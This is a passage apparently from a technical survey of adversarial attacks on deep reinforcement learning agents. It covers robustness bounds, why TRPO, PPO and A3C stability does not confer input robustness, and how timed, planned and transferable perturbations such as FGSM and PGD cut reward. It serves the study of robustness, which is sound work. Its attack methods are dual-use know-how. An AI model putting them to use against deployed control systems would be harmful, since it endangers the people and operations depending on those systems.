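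If an action has an old probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage, the term grows until the new probability reaches 0.6 and is flat after that. If the advantage is negative, the term grows as the probability falls, until it reaches 0.4. Taking the minimum matters when an update moves the probability the wrong way. If the probability of the action with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.3, the term still falls with any further drop, so its gradient pushes the probability back up. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) writes out this gradient. A decision contributes to it only if its ratio lies inside the clip range or has moved in the wrong direction for its advantage.

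PPO is designed to keep updates small, as TRPO is, but it does not enforce a limit. Once the probability in the example has passed 0.6, that decision no longer affects the update, but nothing moves the probability back. Other decisions in the batch change the same weights and can move it further past 0.6. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to TRPO's constraint that requires less computation.

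Clipping makes a large difference to training. Schulman and colleagues ran PPO on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was 0.82 with a clip range of 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping, mainly because policies trained without clipping on the HalfCheetah robot scored far below a random policy. All the runs used unaltered observations, so the difference measures only training stability.

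### What steadies A3C

A3C does not limit the size of an update. Instead, it addresses the similarity between successive frames of a game. A network that learns from a single game as it unfolds sees many similar examples in a row, so its updates all change its weights in the same direction. DQN avoids this by drawing old experience at random from a replay memory. A3C runs several copies of the agent in parallel, and Huang and colleagues used 18. One copy may be serving while another is in the middle of a rally, so the combined updates cover a mixture of situations.

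The second source of stability is the advantage estimate. After $k$ steps, the algorithm compares the rewards it received, plus the predicted value of the state it reached, with the value it had predicted at the start:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i}+\gamma^kV(s_{t+k})-V(s_t).$$

The update then follows $\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, where $\theta$ is the vector of network weights. If the agent is almost certain to win the rally, every action leads to a high return. Without the $V(s_t)$ term, the algorithm would reinforce whichever action it happened to take. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ leaves an estimate near zero, which makes the updates less noisy.

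A3C also adds an entropy bonus, which Mnih and colleagues included to improve exploration. Without it, a policy can settle too early on a mediocre fixed way of playing. The entropy of a policy in a state is $H=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is zero when the policy is certain of its action and about 1.79 when six actions are equally likely. The algorithm adds $\beta\nabla_\theta H$ to each update, with $\beta=0.01$ in the 2017 experiment.

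The parallel games and the advantage estimate affect which examples each update uses and how noisy the update is. The entropy bonus affects how widely the policy spreads probability across actions in a given frame. Nothing in the algorithm compares the policy's response to that frame with its response to a slightly different one.

### One policy at two inputs

Zhang and colleagues proved a bound in which that comparison is the central quantity. Their Theorem 5 concerns a fixed policy $\pi$, its ordinary value $V^\pi$, and its value $V^{\pi,\nu^*}$ against the most damaging attacker $\nu^*$:

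$$\max_s\big\{V^\pi(s)-V^{\pi,\nu^*}(s)\big\}\ \le\ \kappa\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

$$\kappa=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}.$$

Here $B(s)$ is the perturbation set and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward for a single step. An attacker can't reduce the reward much if no permitted perturbation changes the action probabilities much.

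This looks a lot like TRPO's bound. Both multiply a distance between action distributions by a constant that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, but the distances are different:

| | Distance | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | $\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)$ to $\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)$ | the weights | the input |
| Theorem 5 | $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ to $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$ | the input | the weights |

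The resemblance arises because the same theorem applies to both cases. *Constrained Policy Optimization* used the theorem, which bounds the difference in reward between any two policies, to analyse training updates. Zhang and colleagues applied it to attacks, since a policy under attack behaves like a second policy, $\pi'(\cdot\mid s)=\pi(\cdot\mid\nu^*(s))$. The theorem therefore shows that a small update is safe and that a small reaction to altered inputs is safe, but not that small updates produce small reactions. When deriving a training penalty from Theorem 5, Zhang and colleagues note that TRPO's regulariser acts on the space of parameters, whereas theirs acts on the space of states.

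Newer versions of TRPO's bound also compare the old and new policies on the same input. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the bound to language models, with a prompt $x$ in place of the game state. Both models receive the same prompt, so the bound does not cover the effect of slightly rewording that prompt.

TRPO's practical rule also limits only the average change in the policy over states that the old policy visits. An altered frame is usually an image that the game never produces, so the rule does not directly restrict even how the policy's response to that image changes between updates.

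### A steep policy that passes TRPO's test

Consider an agent that observes a single number $s$ between 0 and 1 and moves up with probability

$$\pi(\text{up}\mid s)=\sigma\big(1000(s-0.5)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and down otherwise. At $s=0.501$, the probability of moving up is $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$. If an attacker lowers the observation to 0.499, it drops to $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$. The total variation distance between the two responses is 0.46. The KL divergence is also about 0.46, or 46 times the limit of 0.01 that TRPO places on the average change in an update.

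Suppose an update leaves this policy unchanged. The divergence between old and new is zero at every input, which satisfies even the strictest version of TRPO's rule, but the policy is exactly as sensitive as before. Conversely, suppose a policy moves up with the same probability whatever it observes, and an update raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The update violates the rule at every input, yet altering the observation cannot affect the policy either before or after it.

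TRPO's rule allows a policy this steep, and training for reward can produce one. Suppose the probability of "up" is $\sigma(w(s-0.5))$, and "up" is the right action above 0.5 and "down" below. A larger $w$ makes fewer mistakes and earns more reward, so training increases it. Doubling $w$ from 1,000 to 2,000 changes the probabilities only in a narrow band around 0.5. If the agent's visits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average KL divergence is about 0.0008, less than a tenth of the 0.01 limit. Applying that limit to the largest divergence instead of the average would slow the growth but not stop it. The algorithm could still raise $w$ by 20% at every update, which multiplies it by 1,000 in 38 updates.

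The same holds for policies in general. If each update is limited to a KL divergence of 0.01, it can change the policy's action probabilities by a total variation distance of at most about 0.07. If an untrained network moves up with probability 0.5 at both $s$ and $\hat s$, one update can therefore move the two probabilities about 0.14 apart. The permitted steps shrink as the probabilities approach 0 and 1, but eight updates can still take one to about 0.95 and the other to about 0.05. Small steps would protect the finished policy only if training took very few of them.

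### How much Theorem 5 guarantees

Theorem 5 names the right quantity, but as a numerical guarantee it is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\kappa=2\Big[1+\frac{0.99}{0.01^2}\Big]=19{,}802 .$$

The value of a state cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99)=100$, so no attacker can remove more than 100. The theorem is therefore informative only when the total variation distance is below $100/19{,}802$, or about 0.005. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the distance must be below 0.0005. A DQN policy puts all its probability on one action, so its distance is always 0 or 1. The theorem guarantees no loss if no permitted alteration changes any action, but if even one does, the bound exceeds 100 and is uninformative.

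Part of this looseness comes from the proof. A tighter bound follows from the side-by-side argument that Schulman and colleagues used for TRPO. Let $d$ be the largest total variation distance in Theorem 5, and let one agent play normally while another plays under attack, with shared random numbers. At each step they choose the same action with probability at least $1-d$, and until their first disagreement they collect the same rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is therefore at most

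$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma d)} .$$

For a discount factor of 0.99, this never exceeds 100, however large $d$ is. At $d=0.005$, it gives a maximum loss of 33, compared with 99 from Theorem 5.

Even so, the requirement remains strict. At $d=0.01$, the bound allows a loss of half the maximum value, and a loss that large can occur. If one wrong action ends all future reward, an attacker who causes a mistake with probability 0.01 at every step lowers the expected return from 100 to about 50. No bound that uses only $d$, the discount factor and the range of rewards can be tighter.

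Most tasks allow some wrong actions without a large loss. A Pong player who misses a ball loses one point and plays on, and a wrong move while the ball is travelling away may not affect the score. A large distance between the policy's outputs on the original and altered inputs therefore shows only that the policy reacts to the alteration. The loss depends on when it reacts and how much its action matters at that moment.

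### Whether random actions help

Stable training algorithms could still make a policy somewhat more robust to its inputs as a side effect. The somewhat better results of the TRPO and A3C policies in 2017 give this idea some support. Both algorithms train stochastic policies, so an attack that shifts the action probabilities does not always change the action.

In the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.99, the best ordinary policy earns 100 without an attacker and 0 with one. A policy that chooses its action by coin toss in every state earns 50 either way, so it is perfectly robust but earns only half as much as the best policy when there is no attacker.

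For random actions to protect a skilled policy, it would have to stay undecided at moments when the choice matters. A good Pong player cannot do that, since "up" and "down" are not equally good when the ball is about to pass the paddle. Results for undefended PPO policies on simulated robots point the same way. Zhang and colleagues measured the average reward without an attack and under the most damaging of five attacks:

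| Robot | Clean reward | Attacked reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 |

These policies lost more than three quarters of their reward even though PPO had trained them with randomly sampled actions. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of this randomness.

Random actions during training might also help by teaching the agent to avoid places where a mistake would be fatal. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studied this in policies trained with an entropy bonus under constraints, such as a region the agent must not enter. Even when such a policy always takes its most likely action, it stays away from the constraints and withstands noise in its actions. That distance may also give the agent room to recover if an attacker alters its observations and causes a wrong move. But an attacker can cause repeated mistakes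 in the same direction, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out. The paper's experiments used action noise, so they don't show whether the distance is enough to protect against altered observations.

### Whether the entropy bonus helps

The best theoretical support for entropy concerns changes to the physics or the reward function, rather than to the policy's inputs. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that algorithms that maximise reward plus entropy over a whole episode also maximise a lower bound on the reward under certain hostile changes of this kind. In one experiment, agents that had learned to push a puck to a goal were tested with a new obstacle in the way. The agent trained with entropy had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while the standard agent nearly always hit it.

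Several steps separate this result from the 2017 policies:

- In the proof, the agent observes the true state. An attacker who alters observations does not appear in it.
- The guarantee for changed physics requires training on a more pessimistic reward function than the one the designer cares about.
- The robustness appears only with fairly large entropy coefficients. The analysis uses a coefficient of 1, compared with 0.01 for A3C in 2017, although the scale of the rewards also matters.
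- A3C adds the entropy of the current decision only. The theorem covers algorithms that also reward the agent for reaching states where it can keep its options open.

A3C's entropy bonus is weak. If the advantages are fixed, the action probabilities that maximise expected advantage plus $\beta H$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy, are proportional to $e^{A(s,a)/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.01$ and two actions whose advantages differ by 0.05, the better action has a probability of 99.3%. A point in Pong is worth 1, so the bonus preserves randomness there mainly when the choice of action hardly matters.

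High entropy does not by itself make a policy insensitive to changes in its input either. The steep policy above has its highest entropy at $s=0.5$, where both actions are equally likely, but its probabilities also change fastest there. Entropy can help against altered observations only if it makes the network respond more gradually to its input.

There is some evidence that an entropy bonus during training can make a policy more robust to noisy observations. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO policies to control two chaotic systems: the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts. For each system, they trained ten policies at each of five starting levels of the bonus, including zero.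 The bonus shrank steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies finished training on the same objective. The observations were exact during training. Afterwards, the researchers added normally distributed noise at three strengths and measured how much the control cost rose relative to its noise-free level.

In both systems, a moderate entropy bonus made the policies more resistant to noise. Larger bonuses helped further for the Lorenz equations, but for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation the largest bonus made the policies more sensitive again. The product of the norms of a network's weight matrices is an upper limit on its Lipschitz constant, the greatest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. As the bonus grew, this product fell in the Lorenz system and fell then rose in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, in step with the sensitivity to noise.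 The argument depends on this kind of link because a network whose output changes more gradually with its input has smaller distances in Theorem 5.

The result is weak evidence about attacks, though, because the policies were small two-layer networks and random noise is much milder than a deliberate alteration. Zhang and colleagues' undefended Hopper policy still scored 2,915 with random changes to its observations, but 734 under the most damaging attack with the same budget. Because the effect reversed in one of the two systems, a designer also cannot assume that a larger bonus will make a policy more robust. A direct test would repeat the experiment with an attacker in place of the noise.

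### Whether learning from recent games helps

TRPO, PPO and A3C are on-policy algorithms, so they learn from games played by the current policy or a very recent version of it. DQN's replay memory also holds games from much older versions. An on-policy learner keeps seeing the results of its latest mistakes, so it may get better at recovering from them. If an attack causes similar mistakes, the agent should then lose less.

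The current policy's games contain no altered frames, so the network cannot learn from them how to respond correctly to one. They could only help the agent recover after a wrong move, and only if the attacker leads it into positions that it also reaches by accident. As the policy improves, the agent visits bad positions less often and practises recovery less. A replay memory could be an advantage because it preserves the games of earlier, less skilled policies.

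None of the comparisons between algorithms tests this assumption separately. DQN differs from TRPO and A3C in its training data, but also in its loss function, exploration and the way it picks actions. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that PPO recovers better than A2C between attacks, but both algorithms are on-policy, so comparing them does not test the assumption either.

A cleaner test would compare two algorithms that Mnih and colleagues used to train Atari players, parallel versions of Q-learning and of Sarsa, a closely related on-policy method. Both learn a Q-function from fresh games without a replay memory. When they estimate the value of the next state, Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best available action, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, including its exploratory mistakes. Attacking both kinds of player with the same budget would show whether learning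 from these mistakes makes a policy more robust, though it would not test the effect of the replay memory.

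## How a small change to the input causes a large loss of reward

An altered observation reduces reward when it makes the network pick a different action and that action leads to a lower score. The action may change so easily because the network is nearly linear, its top choice is only narrowly ahead of the alternatives, and it relies on fragile features. Accumulating mistakes and chaotic movement may explain why the resulting loss is so large.

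### Many small contributions

The linear argument behind FGSM depends on the network's scores being almost linear within the attacker's budget, and on small contributions from many inputs adding up. Under these assumptions, if all $n$ inputs have weights of equal size, FGSM moves a score about $\sqrt n$ times as far as random noise of the same size.

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) provides a rough check of this prediction. The A3C agent played Pong from a single frame of 42 by 42 pixels, so the predicted factor is 42. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected its play, while FGSM was effective at 0.001, which is 20 times smaller.

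An attack can also succeed when the agent has only a few inputs. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, attacked agents on cart-pole, which has four inputs, and on mountain car, which has two. Under the linear argument, a deliberate change to four inputs should be only twice as effective as a random one. The attacks still cut the reward of agents trained with DDQN, a version of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate Q-values. Trying several random changes and keeping the most damaging one worked better than the 2017 attack.

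The same attacks did less damage to agents that used radial basis functions instead of a deep network. For these agents, the Q-value of an action is a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on fixed points $c_i$:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_{a,i}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|s-c_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that this function is smoother than a deep network, whose output consists of linear pieces joined at sharp edges. Their cart-pole settings support this. With every input scaled to run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ was about 0.47, so moving an input by 0.01 changes a bump by at most 1.3% of its height. But the experiment did not isolate smoothness. The agents probably also differed in how they learned, since Q-learning with radial basis functions typically doesn't use a replay memory, for example. If smoothness is the reason, an agent's vulnerability depends on how steeply its Q-values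 change with the input, and having many inputs is only one way to make them steep.

The assumption that the loss is nearly linear is also doubtful. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, added small random noise to clean and adversarial frames and measured how the policy's loss changed. If the loss were linear at that scale, the average change would be zero for both kinds of frame, but the averages for clean and adversarial frames differed enough to help detect attacks. Part of this curvature may come from the softmax, which makes the loss nonlinear even when the network's scores are exactly linear.

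Kos and Song's maps of the policy's actions around a single Pong frame are more direct evidence. If the action scores were linear in the input, each action would occupy one connected region of the map, but the maps were fragmented. Some of this may be chance, because the policy is stochastic and each point shows the most common of only seven sampled actions. FGSM can still succeed against such a network, because the gradient only has to lead to some worse action within the perturbation budget.

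### Narrow leads between actions

The change an attacker needs also depends on how far the preferred action is ahead. Let $a^*$ be the preferred action, $b$ the runner-up and $g=Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,b)$ the gap between them. To a first approximation, an L-infinity attacker can reverse their order if

$$\epsilon>\frac{g}{\|\nabla_sQ(s,a^*)-\nabla_sQ(s,b)\|_1}.$$

Suppose a budget of 0.001 shifts the gap by 0.28, as in the earlier example. The attacker then needs a budget of about 0.00036 to overcome a gap of 0.1, and about 0.011 to overcome a gap of 3. The required budget depends only on the ratio of the gap to the slope. Multiplying all the Q-values by ten multiplies both the gaps and the slopes by ten, so the policy remains exactly as easy to attack.

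The differences in value between actions are often small because the agent can correct a wrong move at its next decision. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that only delays a guaranteed point by one decision is worth 0.99 instead of 1, a difference of 0.01.

The objection is that a narrow gap makes the mistake cheap as well as easy to cause. That is true of a single mistake, but an attacker can repeat it. Let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ be the value functions of the best ordinary policy, and let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the states and actions that occur under attack. The total loss relative to that policy is

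$$V^*(s_0)-V^{\pi,\nu}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

If an attacker delays the same point at every decision, the agent loses 0.01 each time. The discounted sum of these losses is $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$, the full value of the point.

### Rare errors within the attacker's reach

A network's Q-values are estimates, and their errors may matter more than the true gaps between actions' values. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best action for a slightly altered observation is usually also the best action for the true state. An agent that knew $Q^*$ exactly would then be robust without any special training. The three-state example of Zhang and colleagues is an exception, because the attacker can show the agent a state where a different action is best.

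Standard training minimises an average error, which can be small even if the errors in some tiny regions are large. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the network picks the wrong action in 1,000 slivers that are each a millionth wide and lie 0.001 apart. The agent makes mistakes in only 0.1% of states, so it plays almost perfectly. But an attacker who can shift the observation by up to 0.001 can always move it into a sliver.

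Li and colleagues constructed a task in which a function can have an arbitrarily small average error and still let a small change to the input cause a large loss of reward. If the function's largest error is small enough, an attacker can succeed only near points where the best action changes. They extend the argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, whose objectives also average over states. They prove that such fragile functions exist, but not that training produces them.

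Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, studied which policies training produces in practice. Gradient training is only guaranteed to approach a policy where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best policy. In their experiments on four simulated robots, ordinary training produced policies that earned high rewards without an attack but had little robustness. The most damaging of six attacks cut the average reward from 3,081 to 79 on Hopper and from 4,662 to 336 on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah and Ant, it made the average reward negative.

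Random changes with the same budget left the Hopper policy with a reward of 2,923. This contrast with adversarial changes would be expected if harmful observations are rare but always nearby, or if the policy is steep and nearly linear, so the result does not show which explanation is correct.

### Fragile features shared between games

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looks for the cause in the games themselves. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, which found that some features of a picture help a network find the right answer even though a tiny change can erase or imitate them. Training for reward does not stop a network from relying on such fragile features, so a change that exploits one should work in many frames, and perhaps against many policies.

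To test this, Korkmaz computed an adversarial change for one random frame and added it to every frame of a different episode. In a harder version, the change came from a different game. Korkmaz chose the size of the changes so that random noise of the same size would do little harm. The table shows the loss for DDQN agents on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (a score as low as that of an agent that always takes its worst action).

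| Game | Random noise | Change from one frame of the same game | Change from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

These figures come from a method that favours changes to few pixels. With another common method, changes taken from another game still caused heavy losses in Pong and RoadRunner, but the loss was below 0.04 in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. How well a change transfers between games therefore depends on how the attacker computes it.

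In JamesBond, using one fixed change on every frame did more damage (0.61) than using a new change for each frame (0.10). The fixed change kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. The new changes caused a different wrong action each time.

Changes computed on DDQN players also worked against players of the same game that had trained with a defence, SA-DDQN. The loss was 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong. Both algorithms are forms of Q-learning, so these losses are weak evidence about TRPO or A3C. The transfer that Huang and colleagues found between DQN, TRPO and A3C is better evidence that policies trained with different algorithms share weaknesses. Kos and Song found that an attack on A3C worked as well when they computed a new FGSM change only every tenth frame, and reused it in between, as when they computed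 one for every frame.

Shared directions do not prove that the policies rely on fragile features, because near-linearity could also produce shared directions. In Korkmaz's own theoretical example, a policy gives each action $a$ the score $w_a^\top s$ and takes the action with the highest score. An attacker who wants a bad action $b$ can add $\epsilon w_b$ to the input. This raises the score of $b$ by $\epsilon\|w_b\|^2$ in every state, and raises the other scores by less if their weights are not too similar to $w_b$. If $\epsilon$ is large enough, the same change makes the agent choose $b$ in every state where the score of $b$ was within some limit of the highest score.

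Transfer between games is also hard to explain by useful features, since a pattern that helps a player of CrazyClimber has no obvious use in Pong. The players all used convolutional networks, which may react strongly to the same patterns whatever the game. Korkmaz found similar results with variants of the DQN architecture, but an experiment with a completely different type of network would be a better test of this explanation.

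Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later looked for the single direction that best matches the loss gradients over ten episodes. To test its stability, Korkmaz compared the directions from separate runs of the same policy. As a share of the sensitivity captured by a run's own best direction, the direction from another run captured 99% in Freeway, 84% in BankHeist, 77% in RoadRunner and 49% in Pong. These percentages do not measure how much of the total sensitivity lies along the best direction. In defended policies, the sensitive areas had moved to other parts of the screen, so where a policy is fragile depends on its training as well as the game.

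### Mistakes that add up

An image classifier that an attacker fools 10% of the time is still right 90% of the time. A game can be much less forgiving. Suppose an episode contains 50 critical decisions, and the attacker spoils each one independently with probability 0.1. The chance that none goes wrong is

$$0.9^{50}\approx0.005,$$

or about 0.5%. If each correct decision earns one point and the first mistake ends the episode, the agent collects about 9 points on average instead of 50. If it can carry on after a mistake, it collects 45. The loss therefore depends on how easily the agent can recover.

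*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this compounding over an episode as a difference from supervised learning, where each prediction is independent. One way to study it is to attack only some frames. Kos and Song first applied FGSM to every tenth frame of Pong, about 125 frames per episode, and the attack was not very effective. They then attacked only when A3C's own value estimate was above a threshold, a sign that the agent was close to winning a point. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode but did much more damage because of its timing.

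Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, chose their moments by how strongly the agent preferred one action. For A3C, they measured the difference between the highest and lowest action probabilities,

$$c(s)=\max_a\pi(a\mid s)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s),$$

and attacked only when it exceeded a threshold. For DQN, they first converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. Each attack aimed to make the agent take its least preferred action, with no pixel changing by more than about 0.007. Over five Atari games, attacking 25% of the time steps on average did as much damage as attacking all of them.

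This result also shows that narrow gaps cannot fully explain why the attacks work. Lin and colleagues attacked the frames in which the agent had the strongest preference, where the action should be hardest to change. The attacks still worked, so the networks must have been steep enough for a budget of 0.007 to overcome wide gaps. A smaller budget might succeed only where the gaps are narrow.

An attacker can do more harm by planning the agent's mistakes. In a second attack, Lin and colleagues tried to steer the agent to a chosen state. They trained a model to predict future frames and used it to search for a sequence of actions that would lead to that state. They then altered the current frame so that the agent would take the first of those actions, and planned again from the next frame. In three of the five games, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets up to 40 steps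 away. It was less effective in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model's predictions were less accurate.

### Chaotic movement

In a simulated robot, even one slightly wrong action can have effects that grow after the attack stops. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this growth with the largest Lyapunov exponent,

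$$\lambda_1=\lim_{t\to\infty}\lim_{\hat s_0\to s_0}\frac1t\ln\frac{|s_t-\hat s_t|}{|s_0-\hat s_0|}.$$

Here $s_t$ and $\hat s_t$ are the states of two runs that start from almost the same state. The runs converge if $\lambda_1$ is negative and at first separate exponentially if it is positive. The system is chaotic if they separate in this way but stay within a bounded region.

Young and Pugeault tested SAC, TD3 (another algorithm for continuous control) and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and trains on that model's predictions. They trained three policies per algorithm on each of seven tasks. On the simple tasks (moving a point mass or balancing a pole), SAC and TD3 were stable and Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. All three algorithms produced chaos on the walking robot and the running "cheetah". Without any control, the exponent was zero in every task, so the chaos came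 from the policies.

For Dreamer V3 on Walker Walk, the average exponent was 0.161 per step. If growth continues at that rate, a difference of 0.0001 doubles about every four steps and reaches 1 after about 57 steps. In an example with a SAC policy on the same task, changing the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after 50 steps, and the total reward varied significantly.

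These experiments altered the robot's true state, whereas an observation attack alters only the policy's input. But an altered observation slightly changes the motor command, which changes the true state. That change can then grow in the same way, even if all later observations are correct.

However, chaos does not necessarily reduce reward. Two walking robots can be out of step and still walk equally well. Dreamer V3 scored 949 out of 1,000 on Walker Walk despite its chaotic movement.

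Young and Pugeault then trained Dreamer V3 with a penalty on the spread of its predicted futures, which should reduce chaos. The penalty improved the reward under random observation noise in four of six tasks, but the improvements do not match the changes in the exponent. On Walker Stand, the exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065, but the reward under noise was about the same. On Cartpole Swingup, the exponent rose from 0.015 to 0.024, and the reward under noise improved. The penalty may therefore help for some reason other than less chaotic movement. Because the noise was random, the experiment does not show how much of the loss from deliberate attacks is due to chaos.

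### Which causes depend on the training algorithm

Every algorithm that plays a given game has the same number of inputs, the same patterns on the screen and the same scoring rules. A particular wrong move from a particular position also loses the same amount of reward, whichever algorithm is used. If the network design is also the same, as in the 2017 experiment, these shared conditions can explain why DQN, TRPO and A3C policies all lost so much reward. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise treats the transfer of attacks between algorithms as a sign of a widespread vulnerability.

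DQN and TRPO could still differ in the ratio of gap to slope. DQN's Q-values estimate future rewards, so the rewards and the discount factor limit how large the gaps should be. TRPO can keep widening the gaps between its scores as it becomes more certain of an action, but wider gaps help only if the slopes grow more slowly. The two policies may also reach different positions after a mistake and recover from them differently. They also differ in whether they sample their actions.

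Results for whole games mix all these effects. Lin and colleagues found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of their games, but not in Pong, where Huang and colleagues had found DQN especially vulnerable. Lin and colleagues suggest that A3C was more robust because it played better, but they did not test this separately.

An experiment could separate the effects as follows:

- Train at least ten DQN and ten TRPO players of the same game with the same network design, and compare players with similar clean rewards. Make all of them take their highest-scoring action, so that random sampling plays no part.
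- Collect one set of ordinary frames, and find the smallest change to each frame that alters each player's action. Record the gaps and slopes as well. The players do not act on these frames, so any difference must come from their networks and not from how they recover.
- Leave the frames unaltered during play and override the joystick instead, forcing the worst action in the same share of critical decisions for every player. Differences in the lost reward then show how well the players recover from mistakes.
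- Train new networks to copy the actions of each DQN and TRPO player on the same ordinary frames, and attack the copies. If the originals differ in robustness but the copies do not, the difference probably comes from how each algorithm shaped its network, and not from the actions it learned to take.

Repeating the test with smaller frames or a smoother type of network would show how much the number of inputs and the steepness of the network matter. To measure chaos, the experimenter could alter one observation, leave the later ones unaltered, and compare the rest of the episode with an unaltered run from the same saved state.

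## How the strength of the attack changes the verdict

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the most damaging attack reduced the reward of undefended PPO policies by more than three quarters, but weaker attacks can make such policies look much more robust. The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes for Hopper and for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The budget was 0.075 on Hopper and 0.05 on Walker2d.

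| Attack | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,620 | 3,168 |
| Critic-guided | 4,589 | 1,799 |
| Random noise | 4,480 | 2,915 |
| Maximal action difference | 4,469 | 1,505 |
| Robust Sarsa | 914 | 779 |

On Walker2d, Robust Sarsa removed 80% of the policy's reward, while the first three attacks removed about 3% at most with the same budget. Testing with only those three would therefore make the policy look robust. On Hopper, the critic-guided attack and maximal action difference removed about half the policy's reward, so even a mediocre test would have revealed the weakness.

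### The attacker's decision problem

A tester would like to know the worst-case return. Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues, the method mentioned earlier for computing it, starts from any guess $V$ and repeatedly replaces it with

$$V_{\text{new}}(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big).$$

Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 rounds reduce the error to at most 1% of its starting size.

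This is the standard method for finding the best policy in an MDP, with a minimum in place of the maximum. It applies because the attacker faces an MDP too. The policy doesn't change during the test, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker's action is the observation $\hat s$ it shows the policy, its reward is $-r$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$. Finding the strongest attacker of a fixed policy is therefore a reinforcement learning problem. Standard MDP theory also implies that the strongest attacker needs neither randomness nor memory, as long as the policy has no memory.

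The strongest attack is easy to calculate on a small grid. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave an agent the exact best route to a goal, without using a neural network, and let the attacker report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. The computed attacker repeatedly led the agent into a trap. The calculation is much larger in Pong. If the attacker can raise each input by one brightness level, lower it by one or leave it unchanged, the number of observations to compare for a single state has more than 13,000 digits.

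Testing a policy against any particular attack gives only an upper bound on its worst-case return. The figure of 4,589 for Walker2d was a correct upper bound, but too loose to be useful. The best estimate is the lowest return that any attack has produced, and a stronger attack may lower it further. Establishing a lower bound requires a proof.

### Attacks on one observation at a time

Random noise uses no information about the policy. FGSM uses one gradient. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the FGSM step $K$ times and recomputes the gradient after each one:

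$$s^{k+1}=\text{proj}_{B(s)}\big(s^k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla J(s^k)\big),\qquad s^0=s.$$

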